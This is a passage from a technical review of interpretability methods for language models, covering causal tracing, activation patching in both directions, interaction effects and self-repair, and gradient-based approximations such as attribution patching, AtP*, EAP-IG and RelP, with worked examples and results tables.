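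The score can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose a network chooses between two names, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one is −4, and restoring any one of three layers raises this difference by 1. Restoring one layer raises the probability of the right name from 0.018 to 0.047, so the three separate effects add up to about 0.09. Restoring all three raises it to 0.27, a gain of 0.25, even though the layers' effects on the logit difference simply add up. This can't fully explain the gap, which also tended to appear when the score was logit difference.

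A window also makes the location less precise. With a width of ten, a peak "at layer 15" is the joint effect of patching layers from about 10 to 20. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

### Whether tracing finds the best layers to edit

Causal tracing attracted interest partly because it seemed to show where to edit a network. Meng and colleagues also developed ROME, a method that replaces a stored fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, and used average tracing results to choose the layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers that tracing identifies for each fact.

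They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the maximum possible increase. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

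Those percentages are less striking than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, leaving little variance for tracing to explain. But the high scores are good evidence for the main conclusion, since edits succeeded at many layers regardless of where tracing located the fact. Hase and colleagues also found similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success.

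In one task, they added noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, and edited the network to give the *right* answer anyway. Tracing effects did predict success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

An edit can override a fact by writing a strong enough signal anywhere that later layers will use it, even if it doesn't change the place where the original information was.

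Later results are mixed:

- *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best editing layer, which fits the finding that the choice of layer matters more than the individual fact's tracing result.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares average tracing and editing results across layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in a model called LLaDA but only 0.33 in one called Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers with high tracing effects. Even the 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who were comparing individual facts.
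- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing traced layers with simply editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. Three of the five scores differed by less than half a point. Traced layers did 4.1 points better on one measure of generalisation, but 2.4 points worse on one measure of whether unrelated answers stay the same.

The traced layer can also depend on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings it used. Some researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects the range of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

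Hase and colleagues' result also raises the opposite question of whether a successful edit proves that the location was right. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used classifiers to choose the 16 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A standard edit to these heads made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads usually did little. But when they used an optimiser to find the best possible edit, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones. Of 24 random heads they tried individually, five were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. Although they didn't choose the heads by patching, the problem applies to any claim about location that rests on a successful edit.

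Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied repair instead of facts. They added typos and similar errors to school maths problems, then trained small adapters, each covering about five neighbouring layers, to help models cope. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, patching clean activations worked best in the early layers, roughly 1 to 8. Adapters there reduced accuracy on the altered problems by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points in Phi-3.5 and 2.5 to 6.4 in Llama-3-8B. Adapters in the deepest layers raised accuracy slightly, by 0.2 and 1.1 points respectively. Labiosa and colleagues call the layers flagged by their diagnostics the most damaging places for an adapter. This doesn't quite hold for patching, because the worst result in Phi-3.5, a loss of 5.3 points, was at layers 10 to 14.

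High recovery in early layers may not mean those layers are special. An early patch restores nearly everything that later layers compute from the prompt, including the information they pass to the tokens of a long answer. A late patch leaves most of this corrupted.

### Checking the patch itself

Before comparing layers, researchers can run a patch whose correct result they already know. Labiosa and colleagues ran what they call an identity patch, which restores the clean activations at all layers at once and should bring back the clean answer every time. It did so in 100% of cases in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and 60% in Gemma-2-9B. In Mistral, the figure varied between runs and never exceeded 65%.

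They treated results as confirmed only if this figure was at least 80%. The threshold is a sensible minimum but arbitrary, and even 90% means something in the procedure failed for one example in ten. One possible cause is that typos change how a word splits into tokens, so positions in the two prompts no longer correspond.

Passing this check isn't enough. Qwen2.5-14B passed with 85%, but patching in random noise also restored 20.5% of the answers. The worst single layer restored 26.2%, only 5.7 percentage points more than the noise.

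Armstrong's checks were much stricter. Replacing the answer token's vector before the first layer reproduced an average of 99.6% to 101.1% of the effect in every model, and removing the difference at every layer left at most 0.4%. This precision is easier to achieve when the prompts differ in only one token.

### Recovery above 1

Researchers disagree about whether a recovery above 1 is a warning sign. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended a right or wrong one-token answer to the same question, then copied the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time. In StableLM-2 1.6B, mean recovery was about 1 or higher throughout the network, and 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín excluded this model, arguing that a valid patch can't restore the answer at the first layer and that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1. The apparent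 cause was code that copied states from the wrong layers.

Misaligned layers are a good reason to exclude a model, but both of the general arguments are mistaken. Armstrong's patch before the first layer is valid and has a recovery of 1, as expected. Marín's design should also give a recovery of 1 at every layer. The two runs differ only in their last token, so their activations at earlier positions are already identical, and copying the residual stream at the last token makes all later layers identical too. The results Marín kept are therefore at least as suspicious as the excluded ones, since mean recovery was about 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and about 0.2 in Mistral 7B. Marín interprets this as a failure to find a single layer responsible for the answer, but if the method was as described, it more likely means that the patches didn't work.

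Recovery can exceed 1 when a patch restores the components that support the answer but leaves out some that oppose it. Suppose the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences is 7 because one component contributes +8 and another contributes −1. Restoring only the first gives a recovery of 8/7, or about 1.14, even if the experiment contains no errors.

Wang treats small overshoots of this kind as ordinary. Across five models, patching all three words gave a mean recovery of 0.92 to 1.06. Armstrong found a larger overshoot in Qwen3-4B-Base, where the share reached 1.35 partway through the network. The check before the first layer gave 1.011 in the same model, so a broken patch probably didn't cause the overshoot. Some heads seem to counteract the others. The ten most important heads alone reproduced 1.34 times the effect, and disabling them left an effect of −0.31. If the opposing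 heads read the answer token early, a later patch would miss their contribution and overshoot.

A value of 1.2 is evidence of a fault if the patch should reproduce the clean run exactly, but not if the patch restores only part of the computation.

### Reporting the best layer

Researchers often patch every layer and report the one with the highest score. That score is biased upwards, because the chosen layer tends to be one where random error raised the score. The bias grows with the number of layers, positions and sites tried, and shrinks with more examples.

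Picking the best of many layers can inflate its score by chance, as Labiosa and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-14B illustrate. Layer 23 restored 82.1% of the answers, the most of any of the 48 layers. The average over the first 32 layers was about 72%. With 84 examples, the standard error at each layer is about 5 percentage points. If all 32 layers were equally effective and their errors were independent, the best one would be expected to score about two standard errors above the average, or 82%. The errors are probably correlated because every layer used the same examples, which would lower the expected peak. Still, this is weak evidence that layer 23 differs from its neighbours.

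Publishing the full curve avoids much of the problem because readers can see whether a peak stands out or is part of a plateau. The clearest feature of this curve is a fall to an average of 42.3% in the last third, which is far too large to be sampling error.

Another remedy is to choose the layer on some examples and score it on others. Armstrong chose layers on half of the topics and calculated the final results on the other half, then repeated this on three separate sets of 40 topics. Wang split the examples 200 times for each model to test whether patching all three words was better than patching the best pair. The table shows the advantage in recovery when the same examples were used for choosing and scoring, alongside the average advantage on held-out examples.

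| Model | Examples | Same examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 14 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| OLMo-1B | 32 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The only large drop was in the model with the fewest examples. Selection bias would explain this, but a single case could also be chance. The 200 splits are not independent tests because they reuse the same few examples.

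Testing on held-out data can't correct an unfair comparison, however. Wang's main comparison used the layer where patching all three words worked best. When each combination of words could use its own best layer, patching only the two occurrences of the redefined word also achieved high recovery near the input. This is unsurprising because only those two words differ between the prompts.

Patching from a mismatched source tests whether the content of the copied activation matters at the chosen layer. Wang repeated the patch with activations from a different example, using 50 random pairings per model. Mean recovery ranged from −4.16 to −0.58, and even the best pairing was below zero in every model. When only the activation for "big" came from another example, recovery fell in all 142 cases. This rules out that any similar activation would work. But the other examples usually had a different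 answer word, so the patch may have failed only because it supplied the wrong word. Wang points out that testing whether the activation also links the word to its new definition would require a source with the same answer.

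## When components interact

Patching one component at a time gives a clear answer only if the component's contribution doesn't depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Two tiny networks illustrate the problem. In both, components A and B equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and a third component computes the output from them. The AND network outputs A × B, which is 1 only if both values are 1. The OR network outputs A + B − A × B, which is 1 if at least one value is 1. Both networks therefore output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input.

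| Patch | Change in the AND network's output | Change in the OR network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A | 0 | +1 |
| Denoise A and B | +1 | +1 |
| Noise A | −1 | 0 |
| Noise A and B | −1 | −1 |

Patching B alone gives the same results as patching A alone. Someone who only denoised the AND network, or only noised the OR network, would wrongly conclude that neither component matters. When the AND network is noised or the OR network is denoised, each component appears to account for the whole output, so their scores add up to twice the total effect.

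Heimersheim and Nanda also use networks like these, which show why denoising tests whether a component is sufficient and noising tests whether it is necessary. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the output of the AND network, because B is also necessary and is still corrupted, whereas the OR network keeps its output when A is noised because B is intact and sufficient. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, since the component may depend on another that is still corrupted (in denoising) or have a substitute (in noising).

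A component that is sufficient to restore the answer can also depend on other components. In another of their examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words produces "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted, whereas noising identifies both components.

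### The interaction term

We can write the difference between the two directions as a formula. As before, Y(x, m) is the score on input x with the component set to m, and a and a′ are the clean and corrupted inputs. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the scores of the unpatched runs on those inputs.

- Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- Pure indirect effect, from denoising: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- Natural indirect effect, from noising: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

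Subtracting the second effect from the third gives the interaction effect:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT, the central result of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. For component A, this gives 1 = 0 + 1 in the AND network and 0 = 1 − 1 in the OR network.

The total effect also includes a pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), which is the effect of changing everything except the component. The full decomposition is TE = PIE + PDE + INT. In the AND network this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, so the whole effect is interaction, and there is no correct way to divide it between A and B.

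Every component of a transformer is open to this problem, because the residual stream carries information around it and later layers read the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the score. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if their effects on the score simply add up. It also depends on the metric. Two components that add up perfectly in logit difference will usually interact when the score is a probability.

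Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that noising includes the interaction and denoising leaves it out. This is true by their definitions, but the word "pure" in "pure indirect effect" (PIE) makes denoising sound more trustworthy than it is. Denoising measures the component with the rest of the network corrupted, which is no more natural a setting than the clean one, and one could equally write PIE = NIE − INT. They don't recommend denoising as a fix, and their results support that choice.

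### Heads that disappear

They measured both effects for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. They used 1,000 prompt pairs, and each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. The table shows the mean change in logit difference and the rank for some of the heads in the known circuit.

| Head (layer.head) | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
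|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Copies the right name | 1.09 (2nd) | −0.47 (142nd) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup for the copying heads | 0.48 (4th) | 0.11 (20th) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133rd) | 1.21 (1st) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repetition | 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 (2nd) | +1.06 |
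| 3.0 | Detects the repetition | 0.00 (63rd) | 0.54 (5th) | +0.54 |
| 10.7 | Lowers the right name's score | −1.61 (144th) | −1.25 (144th) | +0.37 |

Noising hides the heads that copy the name. Head 9.6 has the second-largest positive effect in denoising but appears harmful in noising. Four backup heads that behave like the copying heads rank between 4th and 12th in denoising, but between 15th and 128th in noising.

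Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine of them in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one that high. This makes sense, because restoring the information that a name is repeated can't favour "Mary" over "John" if neither name is in the corrupted prompt. These heads do affect the intact network, so noising overstates their importance only if the question is whether they could produce that effect by themselves.

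The interaction also depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. These low figures probably overstate the difference between the directions, since most heads have effects near zero and noise can change their order. But the table shows that the two directions also give different results for the most important heads.

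Similar prompts reduce the interaction but leave some heads untested. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repetition, so all four heads of the same type as 5.5 drop out of the top 26 in noising. The two directions nearly agree partly because those heads are no longer being tested.

Interactions also vary from one pair to the next. The confidence intervals that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report imply a standard deviation across pairs of about 1.1 for head 9.9 (mean −2.28) and about 1.0 for head 8.6 (mean 1.24). The means are precise because there are 1,000 pairs, but the interaction on any single prompt can be far from the mean.

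### Patching several components

Scores for single components also don't predict what happens when a researcher patches several together. For two components,

effect of noising both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where the last term is their cross-interaction. It is −1 in the AND network, where the second loss does no further harm, and +1 in the OR network, where only losing both does any harm.

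Both patterns appear in GPT-2 small. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name depend on the heads that detect it, and all 36 pairs between the two groups had negative cross-interactions. Two MLP blocks showed the opposite pattern in the task about wars that end in a later year. Ablating one lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the other lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891.

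The effect of a large group of heads can change sign depending on whether other heads are intact. Noising the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone. This complicates faithfulness scores, which depend on ablating those outside heads.

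### Self-repair

Some OR-like behaviour arises from self-repair, in which later components respond differently when an earlier one is missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a different kind of ablation and measured a different effect, but their cross-interactions between each backup head and the same three heads add up to a similar 1.06. More than half of that comes from head 11.2, which normally hurts performance but helps when the main heads are removed. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main heads hardly respond to their removal, so "backup" is a misleading label for some of the backup heads.

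McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made the first broad measurement of self-repair. They ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, and compared the layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the actual drop in that logit. (They call this drop a total effect, meaning that of the ablated layer, not of the input.) In the middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. This happened because a later attention layer sometimes increased its contribution, and late MLP blocks that normally lower that logit lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, the random disabling of units during training, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

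*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. Self-repair appeared in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. It sometimes overcompensated, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction.

They traced part of the effect to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the network computes its logits. Suppose (with invented figures) that the correct token has a logit of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head lowers the logit to 14.5, but it also shortens the residual stream, so the rescaling multiplies everything by 1.02. The logit ends up at 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

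Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and advise treating it as a rough indication. Some of the self-repair also came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Attention heads can do the same. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that lower the correct name's score explain 39% of the self-repair after the name-copying heads are removed from GPT-2 small.

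### Measurements on newer models

The cancelling neurons suggest that self-repair may not be a reaction to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons gradually from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of later units:

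E(λ) = own + γλ

The later units' contributions changed roughly linearly as the main signal weakened, whereas a backup that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of those, the slope was negative, meaning the unit supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ explained 65–91% of the variance at held-out values.

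This is good evidence against a simple switch, but it doesn't show that self-repair has a single explanation, as Ahmad and colleagues claim. They studied only one task, and chose units whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth. A negative slope also doesn't mean that a unit opposes the answer in the intact network. For example, the backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute positively as a group before anything is removed, and contribute more afterwards. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in these experiments, but that doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping in an activation of similar size doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

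Later layers also oppose earlier ones in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that neighbouring layers in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 tend to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, the field's most popular test model, which may therefore be a poor guide to this kind of interaction.

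Self-repair may also decrease as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated name-copying heads in six Pythia models and compared the models when the ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The model with 410 million parameters made up for about 0.55 logits, and the one with 12 billion made up for about 0.12. The main reason is that the small model has about 1.1 logits of suppression that can weaken after ablation, while the large one has only 0.2. The loss was also similar relative to the intact logit difference, which is a little over 4 in the small model and about 4 in the large one.

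Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in another model family, OPT, but only for this task. The Chinchilla result of about 70% came from a model with 7 billion parameters, so size can't be the only factor. Extrapolating the trend to much larger models would be risky.

Redundancy doesn't always involve self-repair. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models shown images that contradict what they have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed some answers, and for 85.5% of those examples, ablating any one head alone was not enough. But this could happen even if the heads didn't interact. If the answer has a margin of 3 logits and each head contributes 0.2, removing one head won't reverse the answer, but removing all 21 will. In the experiment, ablating single heads shifted the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

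Some circuits have no obvious backup. For four models, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuit that tracks whether something is alive and then searching for another. The search found no strong, compact replacement, although it could have missed one spread over many connections.

### What the remedies cost

Patching in both directions is the remedy that takes the least compute, with two patched runs per component and prompt pair instead of one. It shows whether a component behaves as in the AND network, the OR network or neither, but doesn't identify the other components involved. For example, heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have positive interactions, but 5.5 has negative cross-interactions with the heads that steer attention, while 10.7 has positive ones.

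Finding the components that interact requires patching them in groups, and the number of possible groups grows very fast with group size. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Over 500 prompts, patching every pair would take about 5 million runs, and patching every triple about 244 million. The 26-head circuit alone has about 67 million possible groups. A search limited to pairs can still fail, because denoising any two components recovers nothing if the output needs three.

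Starting from heads already known to matter can reduce the search. Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows once those known heads are removed. In the OR network, ablating B has no effect while A is present and an effect of 1 after A is removed, so B scores 1. An irrelevant component scores 0. The method needs only two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 runs per prompt for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small.

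When comparing one of the eight known backup heads with a random other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact network did so 67% of the time. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the first method's rate fell to 40%, so it responds to the particular heads removed, not just to damage. Holding the normalisation fixed raised its 94% rate to 98%, which suggests that rescaling had been obscuring the backups.

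The method can find backups only for a set of components that someone has thought to remove. The evidence for it is also weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between its scores and how much each head repaired was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected always completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they did better than the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five of the models.

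## Gradient estimates checked against exact patches

Every exact patch needs its own run, so even patching components one at a time can take too long. Patching each of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small for 100 prompt pairs requires over 3.2 million runs. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched all 14,336 neurons in single layers of Gemma-2-9B, which took 53 to 125 seconds per layer for each prompt, depending on the task. Even at 53 seconds, patching all 42 layers for 100 prompts would take about 62 hours.

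Attribution patching needs only one ordinary run on each input and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. For a component with activation a in the recipient run and a + δ in the source run,

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

Here M is the output score as a function of the component's activation, with the rest of the recipient run held fixed. ∇M(a) is the gradient, or slope, of M at the recipient's activation a. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so estimating another 10,000 effects takes almost no extra time.

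Suppose M(a) = a², the recipient's value is 1 and the source's is 2, so δ = 1. The exact effect is 2² − 1² = 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. The error arises because the slope rises from 2 to 4 on the way to the source's value. In general,

exact effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. In the example, H is 2 and the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, exactly the missing amount. The remainder is zero here, but usually not in a real network.

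### Where the slope misleads

Attention is one source of large errors. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between their attention scores. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only about 0.0025. A patch that changes s to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.03. This effect, called saturation, can make an important component look irrelevant.

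Layer normalisation causes similar errors because it rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before other components use it. In a simplified version with two dimensions and a length of 1, the recipient (5, 0) becomes (1, 0) and the source (0, 5) becomes (0, 1), so an exact patch lowers the first coordinate from 1 to 0. The gradient estimate of this change is 0, because at (5, 0) stretching the vector has no effect after rescaling and a tiny sideways step changes only the second coordinate. The error matters most for patches to the whole residual stream, since patching a single head's output usually changes the stream's direction much less.

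Gradient estimates can also be too small when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score directly with a slope of 1 and lowers it through a later head with a slope of −0.98. The total slope is 0.02, so the estimated effect of a shift of 1 is 0.02. But if the later head's response levels off at −0.3, the exact effect is 0.7. Self-repair makes this kind of opposition between components common.

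### Repairing the gradient

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) address saturation and cancellation with a modified method called AtP\*. When a patch affects where a head attends, they calculate the new attention weights exactly instead of using the slope. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the last example, blocking the later head's layer gives the component an estimate of 1, so it no longer looks negligible. They also provide a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

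Another approach is to measure the slope at several points and average the results. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, do this for connections between components, in a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). They blend the clean and corrupted inputs, usually in five different proportions, and average the gradients. For M(a) = a², the slopes at 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 average 2.8, which is closer to the exact 3 than the original estimate of 2.

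EAP-IG also solves a more basic problem with using KL divergence as the score. When the recipient is the clean run, its divergence from the clean output is 0, the lowest possible value. Every gradient is therefore 0, so plain attribution patching estimates every connection's effect as 0. EAP-IG avoids this by using gradients from blended inputs.

However, blending the inputs changes all the components together, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of patching one by itself. In the AND network, whose output is A × B, if A and B both fall steadily from 1 to 0, the average slope for each is ½, so EAP-IG assigns each half of the total effect. Exact patching assigns each the full effect when noising and no effect when denoising. Splitting an interaction equally may be reasonable, but using more steps won't make the result match an exact patch. This mismatch doesn't show whether EAP-IG finds more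 faithful circuits.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference between the two activations but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Relevance patching, or RelP, needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching. In their experiments, the backward pass followed these rules:

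- For layer normalisation, hold the scaling factor fixed.
- For the activation functions GELU and SiLU, which multiply their input x by a factor that depends on x, hold that factor fixed.
- Where a layer multiplies two signals together, as in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, halve the gradient.
- For linear operations, use the ordinary gradient.

The first rule corrects the estimate in the normalisation example. With the scaling factor held at 1/5, the slope of the first coordinate is 1/5 and the estimate is −1, which is exact because the two vectors have the same length. But the rules can also make an estimate worse. If a layer computes a² by multiplying a by itself, the third rule halves the slope at a = 1 from 2 to 1, giving an estimate of 1 when the exact effect is 3. The rules are designed to preserve the total relevance from layer to layer, not to predict the effect of a patch.

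Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. Each table cell shows two Pearson correlations with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
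| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP did better than plain gradients in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, while plain gradients were already good for attention outputs in six of the eight models. RelP's worst results were in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A correlation of 0.6 leaves nearly two thirds of the variance unexplained, so these results don't justify using RelP on large models without checking it.

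Pearson correlation also ignores scale. Estimates that are all half the exact effect have a correlation of 1. But a single very bad estimate can make the correlation low even if the others are good. In GPT-2 small, gradients estimate the first MLP block especially badly, which may explain much of the low correlation of 0.20.

### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the second-order term directly. This doesn't require the full matrix H, which would be enormous, because a second backward pass can compute the product Hδ. They also use the term to define a reliability score:

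R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

R is 0.5 in the a² example and about 6 for the saturated attention weight. Zhang and Wang suggest treating values above 0.3 as suspect, which includes both of these. In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

One proposal is to calculate R for every component and correct only the flagged ones. This can't save much computation on the basic correction, because calculating R already requires the second-order term. R is more useful for deciding where to use additional computation, such as exact patches.

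The size of the error depends on the type of component. Across four models, the median error of plain attribution patching was 4–7% for attention heads. For MLP neurons it was 33–35% before the activation function but only 4–6% after it, and for the residual stream it was 42–45%. The correction lowered the median to about 1% for heads and 12–16% for neurons before the activation function. The curvature of the activation function did not predict the error, because the error depends on how the whole later network responds.

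On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, AtP\* lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. But Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of AtP\*, and their description of how it handles cancellation differs from the original method, so the comparison may not be fair.

The median error can be small even when errors are large for the components that matter most, so Zhang and Wang also report the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects. The five-step version of their correction divides the patch into five smaller changes and corrects each one.

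| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
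| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction made the Pythia-410M result much worse. This can happen when a patch is too large for the curvature at the starting point to predict its effect, and smaller steps prevent it. For example, when the attention difference s goes from −2 to 8, the attention weight rises by 0.88. The linear estimate of that rise is 1.05, and adding the second-order term increases the estimate to 5.05.

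The factual recall results are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang point out that averaging a component's gradient along the whole path to its source value should recover the exact effect. But with ten points on that path, the error was still 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-410M on indirect objects, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. If adding points doesn't help, curvature probably isn't the main cause of the remaining error. The exact patches and the gradients may have measured slightly different things.

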